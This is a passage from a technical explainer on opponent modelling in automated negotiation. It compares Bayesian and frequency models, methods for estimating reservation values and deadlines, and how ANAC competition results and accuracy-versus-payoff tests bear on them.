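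The agent has seen the same offers and is just as confident, but it has the priorities wrong. It now estimates the employee's utility for (low, 3, early) at 0.14, far below the 0.5 it expects from the middle settlement, so it has little reason to propose a deal that would be better for both. The fourth offer reinforces the error by raising the probability of H2 to 0.97.

Each move on the start date lowers the employee's utility by half of that issue's weight, so a loss of 0.05 implies a weight of 0.1 and a loss of 0.15 implies a weight of 0.3. The employer sees the move but not the loss, so it can't tell an employee who cares little about the start date and concedes slowly from one who cares more and concedes fast. If it assumes a loss of 0.10, halfway between the two, both hypotheses keep a probability of 0.5. An agent that sees only offers can't separate what the other party wants from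 how fast that party concedes unless it assumes something about one of them.

A larger σ reduces the error but does not correct it. With σ at 0.3, the wrong pace gives H2 a probability of only 0.57, but the right pace also gives H1 at most 0.57.

The problem also appears in tests. Baarslag, Hendrikx and colleagues, in *Measuring the Performance of Online Opponent Models in Automated Bilateral Negotiation*, ran 17,920 negotiations with different models inside the same bidding strategies. One opponent offered every possible deal in order, from its best to its worst. It never raises its demands, but its pace depends on how many deals lie at each level of utility. Against it, the scalable Bayesian model lowered the agent's utility by 0.054 compared with using no model, its worst result against the eight opponents. HardHeaded's frequency model raised utility by 0.006. Slow computation may explain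 part of the loss, since this opponent moves down its list only when it gets a reply. But Agent Smith's frequency model was about equally slow and lost only 0.011, so the Bayesian model's assumption about pace was probably the larger problem.

### Separating pace from preference

An agent can consider several possible concession paces and estimate them together with the opponent's preferences. Baarslag and colleagues describe the 2008 method this way in their survey, with probabilities over a set of concession strategies, but Hindriks and Tykhonov's experiments used only a single linear strategy.

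In the job negotiation, the agent could start with four equally likely combinations, pairing H1 or H2 with a fall of 0.05 or 0.15 per offer. After three offers, H1 with the slow pace and H2 with the fast pace each have a probability of 0.46, so H1 overall is back at 0.5. The agent now knows that the two explanations fit equally well, which is better than being confident in the wrong one. The fourth offer raises H1 to 0.66, because a drop in salary departs less from a steady pace under H1 than under H2. If the employee then offers (high, 2, early), giving up a remote day to get the high salary back, H1 reaches 0.85. These gains depend on assuming that the employee keeps to one pace. An agent that allows for sudden changes would learn less from the same offers.

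Chang and Fujita (2023), in *A Scalable Opponent Model Using Bayesian Learning for Automated Bilateral Multi-issue Negotiation*, assume that the counterpart tends to concede over time, but not at any particular pace. A hypothesis loses probability only if it implies that the latest offer is worth more to the counterpart than the one before. As with comparing pairs of offers, the employee's first four offers would leave H1 and H2 at 0.5 each. Under H2, the fifth offer is worth more to the employee than the fourth, so with σ at 0.1, the probability of H1 would rise above 0.95. The model avoids the mistake about pace, but it cannot distinguish between the hypotheses until the counterpart makes an offer that trades one issue against another.

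Chang and Fujita generated sequences of 5,000 offers from 27 agents and measured the correlation between estimated and true utilities, where 1 is a perfect match. Some agents conceded so early that their target fell to about 0.37 within the first 50 offers. Against these agents, the scalable version of the 2008 method had a correlation of −0.30, so it tended to rate deals that were worse for the counterpart above deals that were better for it. The new model reached 0.78. Against agents that conceded steadily, the older method reached 0.47 and the new model 0.77.

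Past negotiations can supply a better starting point than equal probabilities. According to the survey, Rahman and colleagues estimate the issue weights from earlier talks, which also leaves fewer hypotheses to update. Coehoorn and Jennings use past talks to learn how the size of a change between two offers relates to the weight of the issue. These methods need records of similar parties bargaining over similar issues, and even a strong prior may not make up for a wrong assumption about how fast the other side concedes. In the example with the assumed fall of 0.15, the employer would need starting odds of more than 12 to 1 on H1 to favour it after three offers. If H1 started with a probability of 0.9, it would end at only 0.42.

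Evidence other than offers can help because it doesn't depend on the assumed pace. *Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation* (Konishi, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2026) keeps the 2008 likelihood for offers and multiplies it by a likelihood for the counterpart's statements. This cut the average squared error from 189 to 159 in a six-party negotiation. The method assumes the statements are broadly truthful. *Distilling Bayesian Belief States into Language Models for Auditable Negotiation* (2026) also keeps explicit probabilities for the six possible rankings of three issues, but uses a language model to interpret the dialogue.

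### How the method compares with counting

Bayesian updating can learn more from a few offers than methods that only track which issues changed, because it also uses the size of each concession. Hindriks and Tykhonov had in mind short negotiations of about 5 to 30 moves. They assume that the utility the opponent aims for falls to zero after 20 rounds, so an agent that exchanges thousands of offers needs to assume a much smaller decrease per round.

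The shapes also let the agent infer how much the counterpart values options it has never offered. If the employee opens with a high salary, it becomes more probable that value rises steadily with salary, which would mean the employee likes the lowest salary least. Counting can't distinguish between two options that have never come up. However, the shapes require options with a natural order, such as salaries. Counting is simpler for unordered options such as laptop brands.

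Counting needs much less computing. Baarslag and colleagues gave each negotiation three minutes. Agents with the scalable Bayesian model got through an average of 4,836 rounds, against 7,218 with HardHeaded's model. The researchers then repeated the tests with the clock stopped during each round, so that slow models had all the time they needed:

| Model | Average utility, three-minute deadline | Average utility, clock stopped |
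|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7125 | 0.7050 |
| Scalable Bayesian | 0.7077 | 0.7124 |
| IAMhaggler's Bayesian | 0.7178 | 0.7111 |
| HardHeaded's frequency model | 0.7260 | 0.7196 |

When given time to compute, the scalable Bayesian model did better than no model, but it gained only about half as much as counting did, so its slowness can't be the whole explanation. IAMhaggler's version saves time by updating only on offers it hasn't seen before. Baarslag and colleagues suspect that this is also why it did poorly even with time to compute, since it learns nothing from a slow counterpart's repeated offers.

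Counting is not always safer when a counterpart concedes at an unexpected pace. In Chang and Fujita's tests against agents that conceded early, HardHeaded's model had a correlation of −0.48, worse than the 2008 method. Such agents spend most of the talks proposing deals they don't much like, so counting makes the options in those deals look like favourites. Hao and Leung's option-counting model matched or beat Chang and Fujita's own in six of the nine groups of opponents, but its correlation fell to −0.35 against the early conceders.

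The Bayesian method's assumptions are at least easier to find and change than a frequency model's. The expected pace appears in a formula, where a designer can adjust it, while a frequency model has no such figure. Hindriks and Tykhonov suggest watching the probabilities for a warning sign: if they stay nearly equal, the agent isn't learning and might do better to hold firm and wait for an acceptable offer. This check wouldn't catch the mistake in the job negotiation, where the wrong pace produced a confident answer and a perfect fit. Rerunning the same offers at several paces would catch it, because the favoured hypothesis changes once the assumed fall passes 0.10.

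## Estimating the walk-away point, the deadline and the next offer

An employer that knew the employee's weights exactly could work out what all 27 deals in the job negotiation are worth to the employee, but not which ones the employee would accept, because that depends on the employee's reservation value. If the employee would take anything worth at least 0.25, the employer can get (low, 2, early), worth 0.95 to itself. If the reservation value is 0.55, the employer can get at most 0.9, from (low, 3, early). At 0.75 it can get only 0.6, from (medium, 3, early). If the employee needs more than 0.9 and the employer needs at least 0.25, no deal is acceptable to both, and they would do better to stop negotiating.

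Most methods for estimating the opponent's walk-away point were developed for bargaining over a single price, and they rely on concessions dwindling as the deadline approaches. Baarslag and colleagues found no method that estimated a walk-away point or a deadline in this way for negotiations over several issues, where the possible deals have no obvious order from best to worst.

### Three prices from a seller

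Suppose a seller asks for 100, then 90, then 84. A buyer might assume that each new price closes the same fraction of the distance to the seller's limit. The limit must then be 75, because the distances are 25, 15 and 9, and each is 60% of the one before. For any three prices, the formula is

limit = (p₁p₃ − p₂²) / (p₁ + p₃ − 2p₂)

The bottom of the fraction is the amount by which the concessions are shrinking. Here they go from 10 to 6, so the buyer divides by only 4, and small errors become large ones. Had the third price been 85, the estimated limit would be 80. A change of 1 in the offer moves the estimate by 5, and errors in the other direction do more damage:

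| Third price | Estimated limit |
|---|---|
| 85 | 80 |
| 84 | 75 |
| 83 | 66.7 |
| 82 | 50 |
| 80 | none, because the concessions aren't shrinking |

A buyer that can pay up to 78 sees room for a deal if it estimates the seller's limit at 75, but not if it estimates 80. A seller whose limit is 75 can exploit this by asking for 85 instead of 84, which makes its limit look like 80. The seller loses little by doing so unless the buyer believes the limit is 80 and walks away.

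### Bayesian learning of a reservation price

The oldest and most popular method in Baarslag and colleagues' survey, by Dajun Zeng and Katia Sycara, applies Bayesian updating to a list of possible reservation prices. The agent bases its starting probabilities on earlier negotiations. It then updates them after each offer using what it knows about how such parties usually bargain, for instance that an opening offer tends to be far from the reservation price.

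In the price example, suppose the buyer has learned from past deals that sellers close about 40% of the remaining distance with each offer. The buyer considers limits of 70, 75 and 80 equally likely, and expects actual prices to differ from the predicted ones with a standard deviation of 2.

| Possible limit | Predicted price after 100 | Predicted price after 90 | Probability after seeing 90 and 84 |
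|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 88 | 82 | 0.21 |
| 75 | 90 | 84 | 0.58 |
| 80 | 92 | 86 | 0.21 |

The weighted average is 75 again, but the probabilities now also give a measure of uncertainty, a standard deviation of about 3.3. A buyer who can pay 78 therefore shouldn't be sure that a deal is possible. The estimate is also steadier, rising only to 76 if the third price is 85.

The buyer gets this stability by treating the seller's pace as known, which is as risky here as it is when estimating preferences. A seller with a limit of 80 who closes half the distance each time would also ask for 100, 90 and 85, and the buyer would underestimate that seller's limit by 4. The buyer also assigns probabilities only to the listed limits, so if the true limit is an unlisted value such as 60, no evidence can lead the buyer to it.

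According to TU Delft's *Papers*, a set of research notes from 2011, Zeng and Sycara found that in single-issue bargaining, learning improved the quality of the bargain and had a good effect on the number of proposals exchanged. When both agents learned, they reached a better compromise.

### Fitting a concession curve

An agent without records of past deals can try to estimate the pace and the limit together. It assumes that the counterpart's offers follow a curve of a certain shape, then searches for the version of the curve that comes closest to the offers so far. This is non-linear regression. Many agents do follow such a curve, because the standard time-based tactics set their target by a formula. For a seller who opens at 100, it amounts to

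price = 100 − (100 − limit) × tᵉ

where *t* is the share of the time used and *e* sets the pace. A seller with an *e* well above 1 concedes almost nothing until the end, a style that researchers call Boulware. One with an *e* below 1 concedes early and is a Conceder.

The formula ties the limit to the deadline, since the seller reaches its limit only when time runs out. Prices of 100, 90 and 84 at equal intervals give an *e* of about 0.68. The limit is then 74.4 if the seller's deadline falls four intervals after the opening, or 59 if it falls after eight. Both combinations of deadline and limit fit the three prices exactly and predict the same next price, 78.9, so further offers can't show which is right until the earlier deadline has passed.

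A buyer that knows either the deadline or the limit can therefore calculate the other. Baarslag and colleagues describe work by Sim and others that uses this link when the deadline is private. Yu and colleagues estimate both values by fitting a curve in every round and using the result to improve a set of Bayesian hypotheses.

Some counterparts ignore time and instead match the other side's concessions or respond to how much of some resource is left. Hou's method fits a time-based curve and a resource-based one and keeps the better match. If both leave too large an error, it classifies the counterpart as reacting to the agent's own behaviour. A large error therefore indicates that the assumed curve is wrong, but the error can't distinguish between cases like the two deadlines above, where both fits are perfect.

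*Developing a negotiator*, a tutorial for the 2024 Automated Negotiation League (ANL), the main league of the negotiating agents competition, includes a short program that fits such a curve. The program restricts *e* to between 0.2 and 5. It also assumes that the counterpart never offers a deal below its own reservation value, so it caps the estimate at the value to the counterpart of the worst offer the counterpart has made for itself. The fitting routine also returns a covariance matrix, from which the agent could calculate how uncertain the estimate is, but the program discards the matrix and uses the estimate as if it were exact.

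In the second half of talks with an agent that conceded according to the time elapsed, the program proposed only deals that both sides could accept. But when the other agent was also fitting curves, the program kept proposing deals that were worse for that agent than no agreement. In a small tournament on one scenario, it scored 0.562, behind a plain Boulware agent with no opponent model, which scored 0.649. One scenario is limited evidence, but holding out until the end is evidently a strong strategy even for an agent that learns nothing.

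### Forecasting the next offers

An agent can also predict the counterpart's later offers without estimating the counterpart's limit. The first version of IAMhaggler, a competition agent by Colin Williams and colleagues, did this with regression. According to TU Delft, it fitted a curve to the counterpart's bids, reduced the later values to account for delay, and planned its own concessions around the curve's highest point.

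IAMhaggler2011 uses a Gaussian process, which doesn't require a formula for the curve. The agent divides the talks into a small number of time windows and records only the best offer from each to reduce noise. The Gaussian process then forecasts an expected value and a spread around it for every future moment. The agent measures each offer by its own utility, so the forecast doesn't require an estimate of the counterpart's preferences.

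The forecast helps the agent decide whether to wait. Suppose it expects offers worth 0.6 halfway through the talks and 0.7 at the deadline, but delay gradually halves the value of any deal by the deadline. After that loss, the offers are worth 0.42 and 0.35, so the agent should aim to settle by the halfway point. Baarslag and colleagues report that the agent came third in the 2011 competition. It did much better than its rivals in negotiations with many possible deals, but was only about average in small ones.

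Buron, Guessoum and Ductor (2019), in *MCTS-based Automated Negotiation Agent*, give the calculation. The designer first chooses a kernel, a function *k* that sets how closely two offers should resemble each other given the time between them. For a future turn x*,

forecast = K\* K⁻¹ y

variance = k(x\*, x\*) − K\* K⁻¹ K\*ᵀ

where y lists the past offers, K holds the kernel's value for every pair of past turns, and K\* holds its values between the future turn and each past one. The further ahead the agent looks, the less the past offers resemble the future one and the larger the variance becomes.

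Take the seller's three prices as turns 1 to 3. Suppose the buyer assumes beforehand that prices vary around 90 with a standard deviation of 10, and uses a common bell-shaped kernel with a length scale of two turns:

| Turn | Forecast price | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 84.2 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 87.3 | 5.7 |
| 8 | 90.2 | 10.0 |

The forecast for turn 8 is useless because it has returned to the assumed average, which would require the seller to take back its concessions. But the standard deviation has also returned to 10, so the buyer can see that the three prices are almost no help in predicting an offer five turns away. A designer could prevent the return to the average by assuming a falling trend from the start, but that would bring back some of the guesswork of curve fitting.

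The variance formula doesn't contain y, so once the designer has fixed the kernel, the stated uncertainty depends only on when the offers arrived. A seller who bargains erratically produces the same standard deviations as one who concedes smoothly. The choice of kernel therefore matters a great deal. Buron and colleagues tested several kernels on negotiations between finalists of the 2014 competition. The predicted offers were off by an average of 17.8 units with the best kernel and 43.3 with the bell-shaped one.

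Their own agent uses the spread directly, drawing many possible replies from the forecast, likelier ones more often, and simulating how the talks might continue after each. It does this because it bargains without a known deadline and so can't plan around a concession curve.

All these forecasts are harder to make because the counterpart may be adapting too. Baarslag and colleagues call this a moving target problem. An agent that changes its offers in response to a forecast may also change the behaviour it was forecasting.

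### How ChargingBoul classifies its counterpart

An agent that meets the same opponent repeatedly can use a cruder method and note what kind of bargainer it was last time. ChargingBoul entered the 2022 competition, where it negotiated with each opponent 50 times in a row. *ChargingBoul*, a December 2025 paper, explains how the agent calculates two numbers from the opponent's offers at the end of each negotiation.

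The unique bid index shows how late the opponent began making new offers. The agent splits the list of offers in half and counts the different offers in each part. If the later half has more, it adds 1 to the index and repeats the process on that half, and otherwise it stops. The average utility index works the same way but compares how much the offers were worth on average. At the start of the next negotiation the agent applies this rule:

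- If the unique bid index is 5 or more, the opponent is Boulware.
- If it is below 5 and the average utility index is 2 or less, the opponent is a Hardliner, which hardly concedes at all.
- Otherwise the opponent is a Conceder.

An index of 5 means that the later part had more variety in five successive comparisons, the last of which concerned the final sixteenth of the offers. ChargingBoul responds by conceding just as late. Its target utility is

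target = m + (1 − m)(1 − t^(1/E))

where *m* is the lowest target it will reach, normally 0.5, and *E* is 0.2 × 2^(5 − index) for a Boulware opponent. With a tenth of the time left, its target is 0.70 if the index was 5 and 0.94 if it was 7.

In the last moments against a Boulware opponent, it lowers *m* to 0.3. It may then propose the best offer it has received, if that offer is worth more than 0.3 to itself and, by its estimate, less than 0.6 to the opponent. Against a Conceder, it sets *m* to 0.4 from the start to secure a deal. It makes no extra concessions to a Hardliner, on the reasoning that an agent that never gives way needs the agreement more over a whole tournament.

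The rule gives a label without a measure of confidence, and a single comparison can end the count. Suppose an opponent makes all its concessions in the first half and then repeats its final offer. The first half contains more different offers, so the unique bid index is 0. The second half is worth more on average, which adds 1 to the other index, but the offers don't change within that half, so the count stops and ChargingBoul would label this early conceder a Hardliner.

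ChargingBoul came second in 2022 with an average utility of 0.724, only 0.001 behind the winner. When the organisers reran the tournament after competitors fixed a bug in their agent, ChargingBoul came first with 0.742. It also came first when the agents ran without their learning mechanisms, which makes it doubtful that the classification was the main reason for its success. Its default strategy, which holds firm for most of the talks and varies its offers at random, may have been enough. In a later test by another team, against a different set of strong agents, it came tenth.

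### What the league has asked agents to infer

The competition (ANAC for short) has since changed what agents have to find out. ANAC's *Automated Negotiation League (ANL) 2024* (2023) describes a challenge in which each agent knew its counterpart's utility for every deal but not the counterpart's reservation value, the point at which it would walk away. In the job negotiation, the employer would know the employee's weights but not the reservation value of 0.55.

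Aydoğan, Baarslag and colleagues (2025), in *[COMP24] The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) 2024 Challenges and Results*, report that entrants estimated the limit with curve fitting and linear regression (CARCAgent), Bayesian learning (NayesianNice) and neural networks (AgentRenting2024). Most agents waited until the last moment to make a move, since the rules did not penalise delay. The winner, Shochan, adapted to the type of scenario as well as the opponent's behaviour. Where a concession would benefit the opponent more, it conceded gradually instead of waiting.

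ANAC (2024) lists scores for all ten finalists, but these measure the deals, not the accuracy of the estimates. Shochan gained an average of 0.4051 over its reservation value, just ahead of UOAgent at 0.4038, with AgentRenting2024 third at 0.3939. CARCAgent came eighth with 0.3130, but was second only to Shochan on a separate score for reaching deals that are fair to both sides. An agent needs to know both reservation values to locate the fair deal as the league defines it, so CARCAgent may have estimated its opponents' reservation values well but gained little from doing so. It may also just have been more willing to concede.

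The 2025 league made inference harder but gave no separate reward for it. In ANAC's *Automated Negotiation League (ANL) 2025* (2025), one agent negotiated with several others in turn, without knowing their preferences, and its result depended on the combination of deals. For example, an agent buying ten items had to judge, before settling with the first seller, how many a later one might supply. ANAC's *ANL 2025* (2025) lists RUFL and SAC Agent as joint winners.

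ANAC's *Automated Negotiation League (ANL) 2026* (2026) hides both the counterpart's utility function and its reservation value, though agents know the number of rounds. On top of their gains from the deal, the two agents split one extra point in proportion to how accurately each has estimated the other's ranking of the possible deals. If one agent's estimate scores 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1 and the other's scores 0.4, the first gets two thirds of the point. An agent can raise its share by learning more or by making offers that mislead its counterpart. The reservation value doesn't affect the ranking, so a good estimate of it can raise an agent's score only through the deal itself.

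The rules for all three years forbid agents to store anything from one complete negotiation to the next, so ChargingBoul's method of classifying an opponent by its previous behaviour wouldn't work. An agent has to recognise a misleading opponent from the offers in the current negotiation. ANAC's *Automated Negotiation League* (2026) lists ChangAgent first on a season leaderboard based on 25,600 negotiations. This leaderboard is separate from the final results, which the organisers announced in Bremen in August.

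## Testing an opponent model for accuracy and for payoff

Researchers who set up a negotiation choose both sides' preferences, so they can test an opponent model's accuracy by comparing its estimates with the counterpart's true preferences. An agent can't make this comparison during the negotiation. Researchers can also test the model's payoff by checking whether the agent gets better deals with it than without it. The two tests don't always agree. Much of the evidence on both comes from agents written for the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC).

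### A yearly tournament

*The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition, 2010–2015* (2015) explains that the organisers started the competition in 2010 because contests in poker and trading had already proved useful for comparing agents in a common setting. In the original format, two agents take turns making offers and have three minutes to agree. Each agent meets many others, in scenarios that its designers haven't seen. It knows which deals are possible and what each is worth to itself. According to *A Baseline for Non-Linear Bilateral Negotiations*, it doesn't know the other agent's preferences or strategy. The agent with the highest average utility wins.

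The scenarios vary a great deal. Hendrikx notes that those of 2011 had between one and eight issues and between 3 and 390,625 possible deals. Some also had a discount, so that a deal lost value the longer the agents took to reach it. ANAC's *Automated Negotiating Agents Competition 2015* (2015) lists how the contest grew:

| Year | Agents | Scenarios | New feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 7 | 3 | |
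| 2011 | 18 | 8 | Discount for delay |
| 2012 | 17 | 24 | Reservation values |
| 2013 | 19 | 24 | Bid histories |
| 2014 | 21 | 12 | Utilities that aren't a simple weighted sum |

At ANAC 2015, agents negotiated in groups of three, and the organisers gave separate prizes for individual and social results. By 2026 the competition had three leagues (ANAC, 2026). In one, agents bargain with each other; in another, they manage factories in a simulated supply chain; and in the third, they bargain with people. The organisers plan a fourth league for 2027, in which an agent and a person negotiate as a team against a third party.

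Contests between agents have mostly scored only the deals, so an accurate opponent model helped an agent only if it led to better deals. The 2026 league is an exception, as it awards an extra point for accuracy.

A tournament average shows which agent did best but not why. *The Sixth Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC 2015)* names AgentK as the winner in 2010 and HardHeaded as the winner in 2011. HardHeaded modelled its opponents' preferences and AgentK did not, but the two agents also differed in how they made and accepted offers. An agent with an excellent model can still finish low if it concedes too fast.

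### Swapping one model for another

To find out what a model contributes, researchers need to change it and leave everything else alone. Baarslag, Hindriks and colleagues, in *Decoupling Negotiating Agents to Explore the Space of Negotiation Strategies*, divide an agent into a bidding strategy, an opponent model and an acceptance rule. The parts work together as follows:

1. When an offer arrives, the agent adds it to its records and updates the opponent model.
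2. The bidding strategy lists deals that are worth about the same to the agent.
3. The opponent model estimates what each of these deals is worth to the counterpart, and the bidding strategy uses the estimates to choose one.
4. The acceptance rule either accepts the counterpart's offer or sends the chosen deal as a counter-offer.

Many agents prepare a counter-offer before deciding whether to accept, because they base that decision on how the incoming offer compares with the one they would send next.

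The team rebuilt 17 existing agents in this form. Hendrikx reports that five had a replaceable opponent model, and eight had none but could use one. The other four could not use a separate model. For example, Gahboninho counts its opponent's offers, but its counts don't yield a utility for every possible deal. To check that the rebuilt agents behaved like the originals, the team fixed their random choices, replaced the clock with a limit on rounds and ran both versions side by side. The two versions made identical moves in every test.

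Hendrikx later separated out a fourth part, which controls how the bidding strategy uses the model. The obvious rule is to send the deal the model rates best for the counterpart. If the model may be wrong, the agent can pick at random from the several it rates best. Hendrikx and Alex Dirkzwager also used the framework to build TheNegotiator Reloaded, which came third in the 2012 competition.

### Measuring accuracy

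The most direct check on estimated issue weights is their distance from the true ones. For the counting model's estimates after the employee's four offers, this is

weight error = √((0.3 − 0.333)² + (0.6 − 0.396)² + (0.1 − 0.271)²) = 0.27

A model can have good weights and bad option values, so researchers also compare utilities across all possible deals. One measure is the correlation between true and estimated utility:

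correlation = Σ(u − ū)(u′ − ū′) / √(Σ(u − ū)² × Σ(u′ − ū′)²)

Here *u* is a deal's true utility to the counterpart, *u′* is the estimate, and ū and ū′ are their averages over all deals. A correlation of 1 means the estimates rise and fall exactly in step with the true utilities, even if they are all too high or too low.

Another measure takes every pair of deals and checks whether the model puts them in the right order. The 27 deals in the job negotiation form 351 pairs, and the employee has a preference in 345 of them. The counting model ranks 263 of these correctly, reverses 58 and treats 24 as equal. The table compares it with the fixed-pie assumption:

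| Measure | Counting model | Fixed-pie assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Weight error | 0.27 | 0.62 |
| Correlation over all deals | 0.81 | 0.59 |
| Pairs ranked correctly | 76% | 72% |

The counting model is better on every measure, but only slightly on the last. The fixed-pie assumption gets the weights badly wrong but ranks the options on each issue correctly. The counting model gets the start dates wrong, and it gives one and two remote days the same value because the employee has never offered either.

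In their survey, Baarslag and colleagues recommend the distance measure for issue weights because, they argue, an agent usually needs the exact figures. Tunalı and colleagues think that getting the order of the weights right is normally enough. The counting model's weights have a correlation of 0.99 with the true ones, even though its weight for remote days is 0.2 too low. A researcher who looked only at the correlation would think the weights were almost perfect.

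For a reservation value or a deadline, the survey recommends a signed percentage error, because errors in one direction do more harm than in the other. An agent that overestimates how much time its counterpart has may wait too long and get no deal. For predicted offers, the survey favours the mean squared error, which penalises large misses heavily.

The choice of measure for a whole set of preferences depends partly on computing time. Comparing every pair of deals means almost 18 billion comparisons in a scenario with 188,160 deals, whereas the correlation needs only one pass through the deals. But the correlation is undefined if the model gives every deal the same value.

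### Measuring payoff

The most common payoff measure is the agent's own average utility against a range of opponents, compared with and without the model. To assess the outcome for both sides, researchers may add the two utilities to get the joint utility, or measure the agreement's distance from the nearest Pareto-efficient deal. In the job negotiation, settling every issue in the middle gives each side 0.5, for a joint utility of 1. The nearest efficient deal is (medium, 3, early), which gives the employer 0.6 and the employee 0.75, so the distance is √(0.1² + 0.25²), or 0.27. The deal (low, 3, early) has a joint utility of 1.5 and a distance of 0.

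Each of these figures can be misleading on its own. The deal (high, 3, late) is also efficient, but it gives the employer nothing. Another popular measure is the share of talks that end in agreement, but an agent that accepts anything would score well on it.

A model can be wrong without lowering the agent's payoff. The counting model estimates the employee's utility at 0.67 for (low, 3, early) and 0.64 for (medium, 3, late). The employee actually prefers the second deal, with true utilities of 0.6 for the first and 0.85 for the second. The employer gets 0.9 from the first deal and 0.3 from the second, so as long as the employee will accept 0.6, the employer should propose (low, 3, early) whether or not it knows about the mistake.

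The same is true when the employer has several similar deals to choose from. Suppose its target is 0.7 and it considers everything worth between 0.65 and 0.75 to itself:

| Deal | Employer | Employee (true) | Counting estimate | Fixed-pie estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (low, 3, middle) | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.25 |
| (low, 1, late) | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.30 |
| (medium, 1, early) | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.38 | 0.30 |
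| (low, 2, late) | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.35 |
| (medium, 2, early) | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.35 |

With the counting model, the employer proposes (low, 3, middle), just as it would with perfect knowledge. With the fixed-pie assumption, it proposes one of the last two deals, which are worse for both sides. The two models ranked almost the same share of pairs correctly, but they lead to very different offers because the agent only needs to find the best deal on a short list.

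If the employee's reservation value is 0.55, the employee will refuse every deal in the table except (low, 3, middle). An employer with no opponent model, choosing at random from the table, would pick that deal one time in five. After a few refusals, the employer might lower its target and end up with less utility. An agent can therefore raise its own utility by choosing the deal that is best for the other side.

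### What the models gained in tests

Baarslag and colleagues used the three-part design to test six models taken from competition agents. For comparison, they ran the same agents with no model and with perfect knowledge of the opponent's preferences. They tested each version with four bidding strategies that differed only in how fast they lowered their target. Each strategy took a set of deals of similar value to the agent and offered the one that the model rated best for the opponent.

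The opponents were five simple strategies and three competition agents. The researchers chose some that fit the models' assumptions and some that break them, since a model tested only against suitable opponents would look better than it is. They used seven scenarios, ranging from 27 possible deals to 188,160. They ran the tests both under a three-minute deadline and with the clock stopped during each round. The table gives each model's average gain in utility over no model, and how far the agreements were from the nearest efficient deal:

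| Model | Gain, three-minute deadline | Gain, clock stopped | Distance from efficiency, three-minute deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect knowledge | 0.0160 | 0.0185 | 0.0007 |
| HardHeaded's frequency model | 0.0135 | 0.0146 | 0.0017 |
| Agent X's frequency model | 0.0132 | 0.0141 | 0.0015 |
| N.A.S.H.'s frequency model | 0.0132 | 0.0142 | 0.0018 |
| IAMhaggler's Bayesian model | 0.0053 | 0.0061 | 0.0069 |
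| Agent Smith's frequency model | 0.0031 | 0.0149 | 0.0068 |
| No model | 0 | 0 | 0.0059 |
| Scalable Bayesian model | −0.0048 | 0.0074 | 0.0071 |

Under the three-minute deadline, HardHeaded's model achieved 84% of the gain that perfect knowledge made possible. The gain is only 0.0135 on a scale from 0 to 1, but small differences matter in a tournament. In 2022, the top two agents were 0.001 apart.

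With the clock stopped, all four frequency models outperformed both Bayesian ones. Baarslag and colleagues attribute the frequency models' success to their speed and their weaker assumptions about how opponents behave. Agent Smith's frequency model, however, was slow. It was the best of the six with the clock stopped, but under the deadline, agents using it completed only 4,745 rounds on average, compared with 7,352 for agents without a model.

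A model sometimes does well on one payoff measure and poorly on another. IAMhaggler's model raised the agent's own utility, but the agent's agreements were further from efficient than those of agents with no model, so the model would count as a failure if judged only on joint gains.

The averages also hide large differences between opponents. These are the gains under the three-minute deadline:

| Opponent | Perfect knowledge | HardHeaded's model | Scalable Bayesian model |
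|---|---|---|---|
| Never concedes | 0.0085 | 0.0085 | 0.0000 |
| Concedes late | 0.0015 | 0.0013 | −0.0033 |
| Concedes steadily | 0.0008 | −0.0002 | −0.0055 |
| Concedes early | 0.0022 | 0.0019 | −0.0058 |
| Offers every deal from best to worst | 0.0060 | 0.0060 | −0.0535 |
| Gahboninho | 0.0676 | 0.0515 | 0.0458 |
| HardHeaded | 0.0015 | 0.0000 | −0.0128 |
| IAMcrazyHaggler | 0.0399 | 0.0388 | −0.0036 |

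Gahboninho and IAMcrazyHaggler account for 84% of the total gain from perfect knowledge. If the researchers had left these two out, they might have concluded that even a perfect model is hardly worth having. Gahboninho also accounts for most of the gap between HardHeaded's model and perfect knowledge.

IAMcrazyHaggler makes random offers, which breaks the assumptions of both kinds of model. The frequency model still works because its estimate, that the agent values all the deals it has offered about equally, happens to be correct. The Bayesian models assume a steady concession that the agent doesn't make, and they did slightly worse than using no model.

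### Why a model may not help

An agent can use its opponent model only to choose among the deals that its bidding strategy allows. Suppose the employer considered only deals worth exactly 0.7 to itself. The list would shrink to (low, 1, late) and (medium, 1, early), worth 0.10 and 0.15 to the employee. An employer with perfect knowledge of the employee's preferences would pick the second, and an employee with a reservation value of 0.55 would still refuse it. The bidding strategy is at fault because it excludes (low, 3, middle), which is worth slightly more than 0.7 to the employer.

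Small scenarios create the same problem, because there may be few deals near any target. In the three scenarios with fewer than 400 deals, perfect knowledge raised utility by an average of 0.001. The gain was 0.022 in the three medium-sized scenarios and 0.041 in the one with 188,160 deals. Models also helped more when the typical deal was far from efficient, since an agent choosing without a model then loses more. The correlation between this distance and the gain from the four best models was 0.78, but it is based on only seven scenarios.

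An agent that holds firm benefits more from an opponent model than one that concedes quickly. Few of the deals it is willing to offer are acceptable to the other side, so it can easily miss the ones that are. Perfect knowledge of the opponent's preferences added 0.0180 for the toughest of the four bidding strategies and 0.0144 for the softest. A model helps less against an opponent that concedes readily, because that opponent will soon accept something anyway. For the three of the eight opponents counted as cooperative, knowing their preferences added at most 0.0060.

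An opponent model may also add little when the other side already has one. Baarslag and colleagues expected models to be valuable against HardHeaded because it is a tough opponent, but even an agent with perfect knowledge gained only 0.0015. They suggest that HardHeaded's own model lets it propose efficient deals, which leaves little room for a second model to improve them.

All of this weakens the link between accuracy and payoff. Perfect knowledge is by definition the most accurate model, yet on average it gained only 0.0025 more than HardHeaded's model. The estimates from HardHeaded's model had a correlation of −0.48 with the true utilities of Chang and Fujita's early conceders. In the payoff test, the same model gained 0.0019 against an early conceder, close to the 0.0022 gained with perfect knowledge. The comparison is rough because Chang and Fujita's agents conceded much more abruptly,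 but a poor model can evidently do little harm when even perfect knowledge would add little to the payoff.

Accuracy still matters when the models differ enough. Hendrikx measured both accuracy and payoff and found that frequency models did well on both, as did another simple type that estimates only the option values. But in the same tests, most of the models became less accurate as the talks went on against simple opponents that conceded according to the time elapsed, even though the models had more offers to learn from. Frequency models, for example, can wrongly count repeated concessions as preferences.

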